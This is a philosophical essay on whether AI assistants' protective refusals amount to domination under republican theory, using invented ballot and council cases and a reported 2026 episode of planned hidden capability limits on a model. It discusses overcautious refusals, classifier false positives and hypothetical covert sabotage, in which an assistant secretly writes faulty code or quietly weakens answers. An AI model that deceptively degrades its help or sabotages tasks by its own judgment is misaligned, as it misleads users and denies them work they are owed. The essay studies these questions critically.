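# Whether an AI's protective refusal is itself arbitrary interference under republican theory

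## What do republicans mean by arbitrary interference, and what is a protective refusal?

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is the view that a free person is someone who has no master. It is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Its vocabulary comes from ancient Rome, where a slave (*servus*) lived at the will of a master (*dominus*) and a free citizen (*liber*) did not. The idea later shaped the Italian city-republics and the English, American and French revolutions, then faded in the nineteenth century. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century, and Pettit is still its best-known defender.

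Present-day republicans object above all to domination, which means being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, even if the agent never uses it. A person has freedom as non-domination when no one has such power over her basic liberties, which are roughly the choices a society must secure equally for everyone if its members are to count as free.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) brings this old republican complaint against advertising and social media algorithms, whose owners can sway what people do and think without having to answer to them for it. Some people also appeal to republican freedom to argue that AI assistants should decline requests that would erode people's control over their own lives or institutions. A protective refusal is a refusal of this kind, made to protect the user's own freedom or other people's. But the developer, the company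 that trains the model, decides what the assistant refuses. Users did not elect the developer and cannot remove it, and republicans have never accepted good intentions as an excuse for such an arrangement.

### The kindly master

Suppose a slave's master gives no orders and hands out no punishments, and the slave works, travels and talks as he pleases. Republicans say the slave still isn't free at all, because he acts only with his master's permission, which the master can withdraw at any time. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, quotes the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney on this point: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". By contrast, on the view of freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin made famous in the twentieth century, the slave is free for as long as nobody obstructs him.

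Berlin compared a free choice to a row of doors that must all be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts this comparison and adds a doorkeeper. If the doorkeeper can shut any door at his own discretion, a person who walks through one does so because he lets her, and he controls her choice even if he never shuts a door.

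So a person can be unfree without suffering any interference, and can also suffer interference without being made unfree. The second point matters more for refusals. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, retells Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. That evening the man asks for the key and the friend refuses. The friend has interfered with him, but on the man's own terms, and so has not dominated him. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points out that the friend would dominate him by withholding the key for the same twenty-four hours out of paternalist goodwill rather than because of the instruction. The delay and the benefit to his health would be the same, but he would no longer control the friend's interference.

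Not everyone thinks the republican view differs this much from the view that freedom is non-interference. Pettit objects that the non-interference view would let people make themselves freer by flattering the powerful, since flattery makes interference less likely. Moen replies that someone who must flatter before he can act has already lost options on that view too, because he can no longer act without flattering. He concludes that the laws protecting people from having to grovel would be much the same on either theory. He may well be right about laws, but the two theories still disagree about the master who could interfere and doesn't.

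Republicans distinguish dominium, which is domination by private parties such as a husband, an employer or a corporation, from imperium, which is domination by the state. Reducing dominium can increase imperium, because the usual remedy for dominium is law, and a state strong enough to enforce the law is strong enough to dominate everybody. Pettit (2019) stresses in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards* that a benevolent despot who protects each subject perfectly from every other subject still dominates them all. He asks only that interference become difficult or risky enough that people have no reason to live in fear of their neighbours, since no law could make it impossible.

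### Pettit's definitions

Pettit gives the most recent statement of the theory in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a September colloquium at New York University. He begins with single choices and works up to persons.

A choice is a set of options, say X, Y and Z. The options exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, and it is up to the person which of them comes about. Two ways of doing the same thing count as one option unless the difference matters to the person or by convention. For example, someone who wants to put her opinion in the newspaper can send a letter or an email, and if she doesn't care which, these count as one option.

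Another agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a bicycle. Running the bicycle over removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding it once the tyre has been mended. Telling a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. A penalty also replaces an option, since speaking out and being fined is different from just speaking out. Offering a reward is not interference, as Pettit notes in his earlier chapter, provided the person can turn it down, because the original option is still available. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only prevention as interference, so slashing the tyre would not qualify as long as the owner could still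 ride somehow.

An agent can dominate people without interfering with them, as long as it has the power to interfere at will, "or more or less at will". Pettit's example is an employer who can fire staff for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. The staff then have latitude, but they still depend on the employer's will, which republicans think falls short of liberty. This is true even if the staff don't know about the power, but the employer must know, because an agent unaware of having the means to interfere is not yet able to use them. An agent must also already have the power. The possibility that a company might one day gain such power over people is a reason to worry in proportion to how likely it is, but it isn't domination today.

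Domination in some choices is common and often trivial. On Pettit's account, it becomes serious when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that people need to flourish in their particular society and that everyone can exercise at once. These liberties change with culture and technology, so a list written for ancient Rome would not suit a modern city. Moen gives Pettit's modern list as including at least freedom of thought, expression, religion, association, assembly, personal property, employment and movement, and the freedom to take part in public life as a voter, candidate or critic.

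How much protection is enough? Pettit answers with the eyeball test. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason, arising from anyone's power of interference, for fear or deference. The words "good reason" carry much of the weight. A timid person may cringe before people who have no hold over him, and a brave one may stare down a tyrant, and neither of them shows anything about who is free. Nor does the test demand complete insulation. Trivial penalties don't count, and sometimes the prospect of public disgrace restrains the powerful as well as a statute would. (For decisions by the state there is a companion, the tough-luck test, which asks whether the losers have reason to see bad luck in the outcome and not a hostile will.)

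One of the paper's smaller examples is close to a protective refusal. A local council hires life-savers to watch a beach, and nobody objects to their plans for helping swimmers who are caught in a current or seized by cramp. But Pettit says the life-savers would dominate the beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. He does not assume that they are malicious or bad at their job.

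### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Republicans traditionally called the objectionable kind of power arbitrary. Pettit did the same in *Republicanism* (1997), where he counted interference as arbitrary unless something forced it to track the interests and ideas of the person who suffered it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he switched to "uncontrolled", and Moen reports two reasons. First, people often use "arbitrary" for acts that break established rules, but an act can follow rules that themselves go against the people under them. Some republicans, however, have thought that known and enforced rules are enough to keep power from being arbitrary. Second, the word sounds like a moral verdict, as if only arbitrary interference were wrong, whereas Pettit wanted a factual test of who controls the interference. Moen doubts that Pettit has found one, because he thinks that deciding what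 counts as control still involves moral judgment.

The switch was less of a break than it may appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1997 book already took an act to be arbitrary because of the lack of controls over it. Pettit still uses the old word in 2026, with a warning in a footnote. He distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. In the first phrase, "arbitrary" describes the power and means something like unchecked. In the second, it evaluates the interference and presumably means unjustified. Republicans mean the first, and critics who confuse the two end up accusing them of building a moral judgment into the definition of freedom.

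In republican theory, interference is arbitrary when it comes from an unchecked power, however good the interferer's reasons are. Suppose a landlord may enter his tenants' rooms whenever he likes, but in thirty years has done so only to mend leaks. Every visit was reasonable, but his power to enter was still arbitrary because the tenants had no check on it. To be non-arbitrary, interference must be subject to a check held by the people it affects, which gives two conditions. Under the control condition, they must direct or check the interference, either individually or as equal members of a public. Under the contestability condition, they must be able to challenge a decision and get a hearing that can change it.

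### How an AI system comes to refuse

Any of several mechanisms may cause an assistant to refuse a request, and different people decide how each one works, but to the user the refusal looks like a single event.

The most common kind of protective refusal comes from a trained disposition. A language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing, and at that stage it has no settled habit of declining requests. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations and on scores for its answers. People and other AI models assign these scores, following guidelines that the developer's staff wrote. If declining a certain kind of request earns better scores than complying, the model becomes more likely to decline such requests and others that merely resemble them. A novelist who asks about poisons may therefore be refused because the question resembles one a poisoner would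 ask. Quite possibly nobody decided to refuse the novelist's question, even though the developer chose the policy that led to the refusal.

Many systems add a classifier, a separate program that reads the request, or the answer as the model produces it, and estimates how likely it is to fall into a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a cut-off, the system stops the exchange or passes the request to a less capable model (a fallback). The developer chooses the categories and the cut-off, and can change the cut-off in an afternoon without retraining anything. If the classifier checks requests first, the main model may never receive a request it appears to have refused.

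The third mechanism is the usage terms, the contract that people accept when they open an account. The terms forbid certain uses but don't block them, so the developer enforces them by issuing warnings and closing accounts. The developer's lawyers and policy staff write the terms and can generally change them. A business that builds its own product on the model can add restrictions, and legislation may require a few. But the developer helps shape all three mechanisms, and ordinary users can only accept the result or not use the model.

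A trained disposition is not a person with a will, so if anyone dominates the user here, it is the developer and not the software. In work that Hamilton discusses, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot be dominating agents because they have no wills or intentions, and that handing decisions to them could even reduce domination. But they make an exception for an algorithm that simply transmits the will of its creators. A refusal that a company has deliberately trained into its model, in line with its own written guidelines, seems a fair candidate for that exception.

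### Refusing in the name of freedom

For public institutions, the argument for training an assistant to refuse on these grounds starts from the fact that seizing power takes many people's help. Somebody has to draft the decrees, run the databases and guard the building, and any of these people may refuse. AI systems could take over much of the clerical and technical work, and a system that carries out every instruction never refuses. Training it to decline to help with a seizure of power restores some of the difficulty.

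The argument about private life is that someone who passes one decision after another to an assistant comes to depend on whoever runs it. Hamilton does not write about assistants that refuse, but he holds that the companies behind social media algorithms can influence elections with no adequate means of holding them to account. An assistant that picked candidates for a million voters would put its developer in much the same position, even if the developer had never wanted that influence.

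A republican can answer the objection that protective refusals are paternalistic, meaning that they override people for their own good. A paternalist refuses because the choice would be bad for the person making it, which requires an opinion about how she ought to live. A republican refuses because the request would give somebody unchecked power, and he can object to that on anyone's behalf, however they live. This fits with Pettit's wider claim, as Moen reports it, that a republican state can stay neutral between its citizens' different ideas of a good life.

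The reply is fairly convincing when the request threatens other people, because stopping one person from gaining power over another is not paternalism. It is weaker when the refusal protects only the person asking. Moen argues that strong protection against domination depends on citizens who watch the powerful closely, and that a state which needs such citizens must favour a politically engaged way of life over others. If he is right, a refusal meant to keep someone a self-governing citizen also gently pushes her toward a particular kind of life.

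### Two cases

Two invented cases will keep the argument concrete.

In the ballot case, a voter who doesn't want to fill in her postal ballot asks an AI assistant to choose for her and complete it. The assistant declines, to protect her control over her own vote. In the council case, a mayor's aide asks the same assistant to help build a system that would let one office secretly override the council's votes. The assistant declines this too, to protect the townspeople's control over their government.

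The cases differ in who gets the protection. The voter is both the person the assistant refuses and the person it is supposed to protect, and her request concerns a basic liberty, taking part in public life as a voter. She can still mark the paper herself, but she can't have this assistant do it for her. It is not obvious whether having the assistant do it was ever an option in its own right or only one means among others, like the email to the newspaper. What the aide requests could not be a basic liberty, since one office's secret override cancels everybody else's share in the council's decisions. Granting the request would help to create imperium. Yet the power to refuse the aide belongs to a private company, which the town does not control either, and if that power dominates anyone, it is a case of dominium.

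In each case, the republican question is whether the refusal is interference and, if so, whether it is controlled and contestable. Most people will probably feel that the assistant was right about the council and be less sure about the ballot, but that feeling doesn't settle the question, because the kindly master was often right too.

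## Does refusing to help someone count as interfering with them?

A developer can reply to the republican complaint that a refusal takes nothing away. In the ballot case, the voter had a ballot paper, a pen and her own opinions before she asked the assistant for help, and she still has them afterwards. The assistant has only withheld a service. If that isn't interference, then the power to refuse isn't a power to interfere, and having it can't amount to domination. Nobody would then need to ask who controls the refusals or how users could contest them.

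Pettit's *Liberalism and Republicanism* (1993) gives this reply some support. It describes the freedom that both liberals and republicans value as freedom from interference in the things a person can do "without the help of others". One of Pettit's examples is the freedom to associate with anyone "who will have you". A man whose neighbours all decline his dinner invitation has lost none of that freedom. The voter is also asking for help, which the assistant has declined to give.

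But Pettit allows that what a person can do unaided depends on her culture, and in a modern society people do very little entirely unaided. Suppose a village postmaster refuses to carry one woman's letters because he dislikes her politics. It would be odd to tell her that he had left her freedom of speech alone, even though he has only withheld a service and she can still write whatever she likes. So the developer's reply can't be right about every service, and there must be some relevant difference between the postmaster and the neighbours.

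### Open refusal

Instead of doing what a user asks, an assistant can refuse openly, or the system can pass her request to a less capable model and tell her so (a visible fallback). The developer can also arrange for her to get a deliberately poor answer without telling her, or warn her that she will lose her account if she carries on. For Pettit, any of these is interference only if it removes, replaces or misrepresents one of her options, or credibly threatens to.

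An open refusal looks most like removal, but the voter never had the option that the assistant would be removing. On Pettit's definition, an option has to be up to the person choosing, and the voter could only choose whether to ask the assistant to complete her ballot, not whether it would. Pettit says that an agent can remove an option by force or by "something like agenda-setting". For example, a chairwoman who keeps a motion off the agenda removes the committee members' option of voting for it. A developer that decides in advance what its assistant will do resembles the chairwoman a little, but she took away some of the say that members already had over motions.

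An open refusal, then, removes an option only if the user already had it. Suppose the assistant filled in ballots last year, a blind voter came to rely on it, and the developer changed the policy a week before the next election. She has clearly lost something, but whether the developer has interfered with her depends on the baseline, which is the situation her present one is compared with.

### Worse than what?

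One possible baseline is the past. On this view, a developer interferes if it leaves a user with worse options than she had before, so it has interfered with the blind voter but not with someone who asks for the first time. Awkwardly, a developer that helped people with their ballots for a year and then stopped would be interfering with them, while one that never helped anybody would not. A company anxious not to interfere would therefore do best to offer as little as possible from the start.

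Another possible baseline is how things would be if the other party had never existed, but republicans can't accept it. It implies that a developer never interferes by refusing, because without the developer there would be no assistant. By the same reasoning, an employer never interferes by sacking people, yet Pettit's own example of a dominating power is an employer who can sack staff for speaking out. Without this baseline, the developer can't claim that withholding a service *never* takes anything away.

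The remaining candidate is what a person is entitled to. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks republicans should worry more about social inferiority than domination, argued in a 2023 book that interference either invades people's bodies or property or leaves their choices "worse than they are entitled to". Pettit says in a footnote that this is not very different from his own view. The entitlement test handles the postmaster case well, because villagers are entitled to a postal service but not to dinner guests.

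But this depends on what makes someone entitled to something. If it is the law as it stands, then an employer whom the law allows to sack people for their opinions takes away nothing they were entitled to, and Pettit's example fails again. If it is morality, then nobody can tell whether an act is interference without first deciding what people owe one another, so the definition of freedom again depends on a moral judgment. A republican might do better with a baseline of what people in a society can ordinarily count on, which is at least a matter of fact. Employees can usually count on keeping their jobs, and villagers on getting their post. Hardly anyone yet counts on an AI assistant to complete a ballot, but if people come to, the same refusal will start to look more like the postmaster's.

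Some of this disagreement may be permanent. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019), a critique of Pettit, compares three ways a house might flood. If a storm floods it, nobody has interfered with the owner in any politically relevant sense. If a neighbour runs a hose into the basement, the neighbour has interfered. In the third case, the house floods because the state never collected the taxes it needed to mend the levee. People disagree about whether that is interference, and the disagreement doesn't obviously come from some of them having the facts wrong. An AI refusal is more like the state's failure to collect taxes than the neighbour's flooding of the basement.

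A refusal can also deserve criticism without being interference. Pettit thinks people can have a complaint against a bystander who could put things right and doesn't, such as a state that does nothing for workers whose skills a new technology has made useless. He doesn't conclude that anyone is to blame for creating their situation. Similarly, the blind voter could fairly complain about the developer's timing even if she lost the argument about baselines.

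### Life-savers and border guards

Two passages in Pettit's 2026 paper seem to support opposite answers. The first is the life-saver example, in which the life-savers have the power to decide who is fit to swim, "or at least to swim on their watch". If this means that they can order people out of the water while on duty, the example clearly involves interference, because people who could swim before now can't. But the phrase could also describe a weaker power to choose whom to guard. Anyone could go into the sea, but the life-savers would look after only the swimmers they approved of. They would then only be withholding a service, and Pettit would be calling that domination.

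The other passage is a footnote about whether a state dominates foreigners by refusing to let them in. "Not in a straightforward sense", Pettit answers, or at least not in the sense that involves imposing law on people. He adds that republicans may have other grounds for demanding that certain states admit certain migrants. His answer is surprising because border guards use force, and a migrant who ignores their refusal risks arrest. AI assistants don't use force, and a voter who is refused help can still write without it.

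The easiest way to reconcile the passages is to say that the baselines differ. The sea was open to everyone before the life-savers came, and the council hired them to serve everyone on the beach, so a swimmer whom they turn away or decline to guard has lost something she could count on. The migrant was already outside the country and remains there. But the verdict on the border then depends on who had a claim to be there, and anyone who believes in a right to migrate will think the guard interferes at least as plainly as the life-saver does. Pettit hedges his answer and gives it only a few lines, so it would be unwise to build much on it.

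Someone asking an AI assistant for help for the first time is probably more like the migrant. She wants to use something that somebody else built and that she had no earlier claim to. She would be more like the swimmer if her city used the assistant to handle all its housing applications, since she could then reasonably expect it to handle hers. The software and the refusal might be the same in both cases.

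### Offers, exchange and the threat to close an account

The developer's reply also draws on a common view of buying and selling. If offering someone a deal isn't interference, declining to deal with her hardly seems to be either, since a shopkeeper who won't sell leaves the customer with the money she came in with. Pettit has been relaxed about market exchange, both in *Republicanism* and in an article called "Freedom in the Market". *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* attacks him for this, arguing that he treats the market as a series of one-to-one exchanges and overlooks the institutions that make them possible. An air passenger, for instance, needs a ticket, a passport and a visa. States issue the passport and visa, and they enforce property rights over the ticket.

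The same could be said of an AI model. A developer can refuse a user partly because the law would stop her from copying the model and running it herself. The refusal therefore rests on a power to prevent, which even Carter and Kramer would count as interference. But the state holds this power and uses it on behalf of everyone who owns anything. If it turned every refusal into interference, a baker who closed at six would be interfering with the whole town. The critique treats such conclusions as a reason to reject republican freedom, arguing that on Pettit's premises most people in the world today would be in the position of slaves. A republican will more likely conclude that withholding one's own goods isn't interference in itself, and that the laws of property need public control for separate reasons.

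Closing a user's account differs from refusing her request, because a developer can use the threat of closure to control what she asks about. The employer's power is objectionable because he can use the wages his staff need to control their speech. A developer that warns a user off a subject on pain of losing her account does something similar, because she may also use the account for her work, her letters and her tax return. She can ask again after an open refusal without losing anything, but if she asks again after the warning, she could lose everything else she uses the assistant for. Attaching a penalty to an option in this way is the usual means of replacing it. On Pettit's definition, a threat is interference only if the threatened act would be interference too, so the developer might object that an account is just another service, which it may stop providing, but the employer could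 say the same about a job.

The user accepted the usage terms, but employees sign contracts too, so a warning like this counts as interference on any baseline that also condemns the employer, even if the refusal it backs up does not count as interference. How serious the warning is depends partly on how easily she can move to another assistant. The warning also has to be credible. The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that banning individual accounts is almost useless against foreign adversaries. The threat most affects people who have an ordinary account in their own name and a lot of work stored in it.

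### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried two other responses at the same time, and people reacted to them very differently. On June 9 it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards. Only vetted partners could use Mythos. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable as touching on subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice.

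This is visible fallback, and if it is interference at all, it is interference by replacement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, indicates roughly how much a user lost. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of programming tasks, Fable scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable scored 84.3%, with about a fifth of its attempts falling back to Opus, and Opus by itself scored 82.7%. Whether the two models count as different options depends largely on whether the user cares about the difference. Someone with a hard programming problem would, but someone who wanted a letter tidied up might never notice it.

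Even for the programmer, the case for calling it interference is weak. Before June 9 members of the public couldn't use Fable at all, and afterwards they could still use Opus 4.8 on the same conditions as before. thezvi made this point to people who were angry about the fallbacks, which he estimated affected about 5% of ordinary queries. He wrote that their alternative had never been Mythos, and that in practice it was getting Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good argument, but it uses the past as its baseline, so it will weaken as people come to depend on the newer model for their work.

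The classifiers also caught many harmless requests. Pettit thinks of interference as something an agent does knowingly. Anthropic knew that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, and said so, though it could not have known which ones. An agent can act knowingly without knowing who will be affected, as a farmer does when he sets traps on a public footpath.

Anthropic handled one kind of request differently. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the original system card passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing the chips or large computing systems used to train the most advanced language models. These limits would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would rewrite the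 user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals as it worked (a technique called steering vectors), or weaken the model with a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the people it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

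The passage, on page 13, drew an immediate outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "shockingly hostile". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected other reactions. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, imagined the model becoming slightly less intelligent whenever an Alzheimer's researcher got to the AI part of the work.

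Some critics objected to hiding the restrictions rather than to restrictions as such. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology could be frustrating but Anthropic was entitled to impose them. He objected to "misleading" users and asked why Anthropic hadn't just built another classifier. thezvi also thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for not wanting rivals to use Fable, but that hiding the limits was something "you simply cannot do".

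Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and software that called the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced most of the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what sets it off, so it has to be broad and robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrow. Anthropic had chosen the hidden kind so as to release the model quickly with very few false positives, and it now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a further passage, which thezvi quotes, it warned that keeping the visible safeguards robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. (Willison was pleased about the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this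 category of refusals altogether.)

### Why hiding it changes the verdict

A local can ignore a stranger's request for directions to the station without interfering with her, since she is no worse off than if she had met nobody. But if he deliberately sends her the wrong way, he interferes with her, even though he never owed her directions.

Silently weakening an answer is like giving someone wrong directions. Pettit says that an agent misrepresents an option by deceiving a person about it or manipulating her understanding of it. An engineer who receives a weakened answer from Fable will probably take it for the model's best effort. She then decides whether to use the code, ask someone else or give up on the idea, based on a false belief that Anthropic created on purpose. An open refusal would also have left her without help, but she would have known it. The developer's reply that it only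 withheld a service therefore fails on every baseline, because even if she had no claim to the help, she had a claim not to be deceived about whether she was getting it.

Anthropic announced the policy in a public document, which gives it some defense against the charge that it fooled people. But a user who read page 13 learned only that Fable would weaken some answers, and she couldn't tell whether hers was one of them. The announcement also gave users the limits never affected a reason to doubt their answers. thezvi argues that if far more users start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd, this does more damage than openly downgrading ten times as many requests.

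He also says, in Anthropic's defense, that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, mostly through ordinary training. He's right that there is no sharp line here. Training that makes a model write dull love scenes may also hide a policy from users. But that model is equally dull for everyone, and most people know roughly what to expect of it. With Fable, Anthropic picked out certain requests as they arrived and made the model answer them badly when it could have answered them well. In its revised system card, Anthropic calls the first version "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

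Perhaps some of the people affected had broken the terms of service and deserved no better. That may be a reason to think the interference was justified, but it was still interference. It would also have affected people who hadn't broken them, since even a narrow classifier makes mistakes.

In 1993 Pettit wrote that liberals measure freedom by the quantity of non-interference and republicans by its quality, meaning how well people are protected against interference. Anthropic's original reasoning was about quantity, since hidden limits would affect the fewest people. A republican would reject this measure because, under the hidden policy, every user who asked about training models depended on Anthropic's discretion for an honest answer, and none of them could check whether she had received one. More people run into the safeguard under the visible policy, but they know when it has happened,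 which they need to know before they can appeal.

None of this makes the Fable safeguard a protective refusal, because Anthropic was trying to slow down other AI developers, not to protect its users' control over their own lives or anybody's control over public institutions. Several critics thought it was mainly protecting its lead. But a developer could use the same techniques to protect self-government, and might be tempted to, because someone plotting to seize power will probe a visible safeguard just as eagerly as a rival company will. Interconnects describes a hypothetical model that secretly manipulates a workplace when it judges a use of AI to be unsafe, while making clear that Anthropic had done nothing of the kind.

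### The ballot and the council again

When the assistant openly declines to complete the voter's ballot, it does not interfere with her on most baselines, because she keeps every option she had unless, unusually, she had come to rely on its help. Even then, where the law entitles a blind voter to help marking the ballot, the election authorities normally have the duty to provide it, not a software company.

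The wording of the refusal matters, though. If the assistant tells her that it can't complete a ballot when the developer has actually trained it not to, she will probably understand this as a polite no. If it falsely tells her that asking anyone for help would be illegal, she may not vote at all. The developer would then have interfered with her vote, just as someone interferes with a gullible cyclist by telling them that only idiots ride bicycles. A lecture about how responsible citizens always choose for themselves comes close to the same kind of interference.

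A hidden version of the ballot safeguard would be much worse. The assistant might agree to compare the candidates for her but give her a comparison that the developer has deliberately made vague so that she will think for herself. She would believe she had received expert help and vote accordingly. The developer would have misrepresented an option in a choice that is among her basic liberties, even though it meant to protect that liberty.

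In the council case, an open refusal isn't interference on any of the baselines, because the mayor's aide never had the assistant's help with a secret override, can't ordinarily count on it, and has no claim to it. If the assistant instead pretended to cooperate and wrote software with hidden faults, so that the override failed when someone tried to use it, it would be interfering with the aide by misrepresentation. Many people would approve, and the interference would not be very serious for the aide, since no basic liberty of his is at stake.

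But a classifier that looks for attempts to take over a council will sometimes flag a clerk who is only repairing the voting system, as Anthropic's classifiers flagged harmless questions about biology. If the AI openly refuses to help, the clerk finds another way to do the repair. If it silently sabotages the work instead, the council may count its votes with software that a private company has broken, and neither the clerk nor the townspeople will know.

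## Is a developer's power over users great enough to be domination?

A developer that only ever refuses openly may never interfere with its users, but it can still dominate them, because domination requires the power to interfere, not its use. Developers have some of this power. They can close accounts, and they can secretly weaken answers, as Anthropic's first policy for Fable allowed. But many people have some power to disrupt other people's plans without dominating them. Whether a developer's power amounts to domination depends on which choices it affects, how much users depend on the developer, and how hard it would be for them to go elsewhere.

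### Cheap domination

If any power to frustrate a choice at will counts as domination, then a muscular neighbour dominates everyone weaker than he is, a good talker dominates the gullible, and a stranger in a café dominates whoever wants the last seat, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bring out. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". The charge of domination becomes true of nearly everybody, so it is no longer worth making. Gerald Gaus similarly objects that republicans end up counting barely felt constraints as unfreedom, an objection that *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* tries to answer. If a developer has only the kind of power over its users that the stranger has over other customers, the users have no grounds for complaint.

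Republicans therefore need a way to limit what counts as objectionable domination, and they have proposed several. Pettit treats domination as clearly objectionable only when it affects people's basic liberties. Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, makes dependence part of the definition, so that nobody is dominated unless the relationship would be hard to leave. Christopher McCammon counts only the power to impose one's will, which means being able to make defiance worse for someone than compliance. A plain refusal doesn't meet McCammon's standard, because the developer can decline to complete the voter's ballot but can't make her do anything instead. The threat to close her account comes closer, if she would rather drop a subject than lose what she keeps there.

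### Assistants and the basic liberties

Most refusals don't involve anything close to a basic liberty. Someone whose assistant won't write a rude limerick has not lost a choice that a society must secure for everyone. The ballot case is more serious because every republican counts voting as a basic liberty, but the voter can still vote without software. The developer would have real power over her vote only if voting came to depend on assistants.

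In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) argues that this kind of dependence is already growing. People rely on hospitals, banks, courts and public offices to exercise their basic liberties, and these institutions increasingly let AI systems influence who gets what. A patient who doesn't get the health care she needs may then be unable to find a job. Citizens often can't learn how such a system reached its decision. Even if they could, Maas says, an explanation wouldn't make the power accountable, because a dictator who explained exactly when and why he would interfere would still be a dictator.

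This argument is about systems that allocate care and benefits, not chat assistants, and it rests on examples rather than measurements of how much people depend on such systems. But it does suggest that a refusal would matter when people depend on an assistant for something important. If a city accepted housing applications only through an assistant, the developer's rules about what it will discuss could affect whether somebody gets a home, though the same rules would hardly matter to someone using the same model to tidy up her emails.

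Looking only for serious choices, however, can miss the combined effect of minor ones. Lazar borrows an example from Tom O'Shea about a psychiatric patient whose nurses decide when the patient may use the phone and whom the patient may spend time with. No single decision does much harm, but together they are stifling, and an inspector who checked the nurses' powers one at a time might approve them all. Lazar calls this micro-domination. Someone who does all her reading, writing and planning through one assistant could experience a milder version, since hundreds of minor refusals could add up to a significant loss. Unlike the patient, though, she can usually leave.

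### Leaving for a rival

In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor (2013) argues that republicans should want competitive markets for the same reason they want the rule of law. When one mining company was almost the only employer in Butte, Montana, its workers had to put up with whatever the managers did. Where many employers compete and workers can change jobs without loss, a manager who bullies people loses them, so nobody has to supervise him. Managers keep some discretion, but Taylor thinks it is harmless. He compares it to a diner ordering the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant, which gives the chef power over her dinner. The chef doesn't dominate her, because she expects to enjoy the meal, she could have eaten elsewhere, and his choice is limited to sushi.

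An assistant with its developer's refusals built in might be a chef's choice of this sort. Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) reworks Pettit's alcohol cupboard along these lines. The drinker could choose among many firms selling "commitment services" instead of trusting one friend with the key, and could drop any firm that did the job badly. By the same reasoning, a voter who worried about relying too much on software could pick an assistant that won't fill in ballots, and her neighbour could pick one that will.

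However, Taylor holds that exit restrains the powerful only if people can leave legally and without great sacrifice, and if their leaving hurts whoever they leave. Leaving an assistant is legal, and for many people it is easy. It is harder for someone with years of work stored in her account, and an employee or a housing applicant can't switch at all if somebody else chose the software. It is also doubtful that leaving hurts the developer. An employer who loses good staff loses money, but a developer that refuses a tiny share of requests will lose little if those users leave. In the council case, the developer would presumably be glad to see the aide leave.

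Taylor also worries about who leaves, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman, who noticed that when richer families abandon a bad public school, the remaining parents lose their most effective allies. Likewise, the programmers who complained loudest about Fable are the ones best able to use something else. Taylor proposes making it easier for everybody to leave, for example by giving people information and money.

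Users would gain nothing by switching developers if all the developers settled on the same refusals. Taylor's example of rivals behaving alike is the market for hospital nurses. Hospitals in the same city often agree on pay, so a nurse who resigns from one may find the same terms at the next.

### The same questions put to nineteen models

Biology is one field where researchers have checked whether rival developers' models refuse the same requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set give the same protein research task and differ only in the target. One set, for instance, asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that the US government controls as a dangerous agent. In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to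 19 models from 13 developers, always with the same short instruction to be helpful. Other AI models then sorted the answers. An answer counts as a strict refusal if it declines or deflects the task, but not if it gives hedged help.

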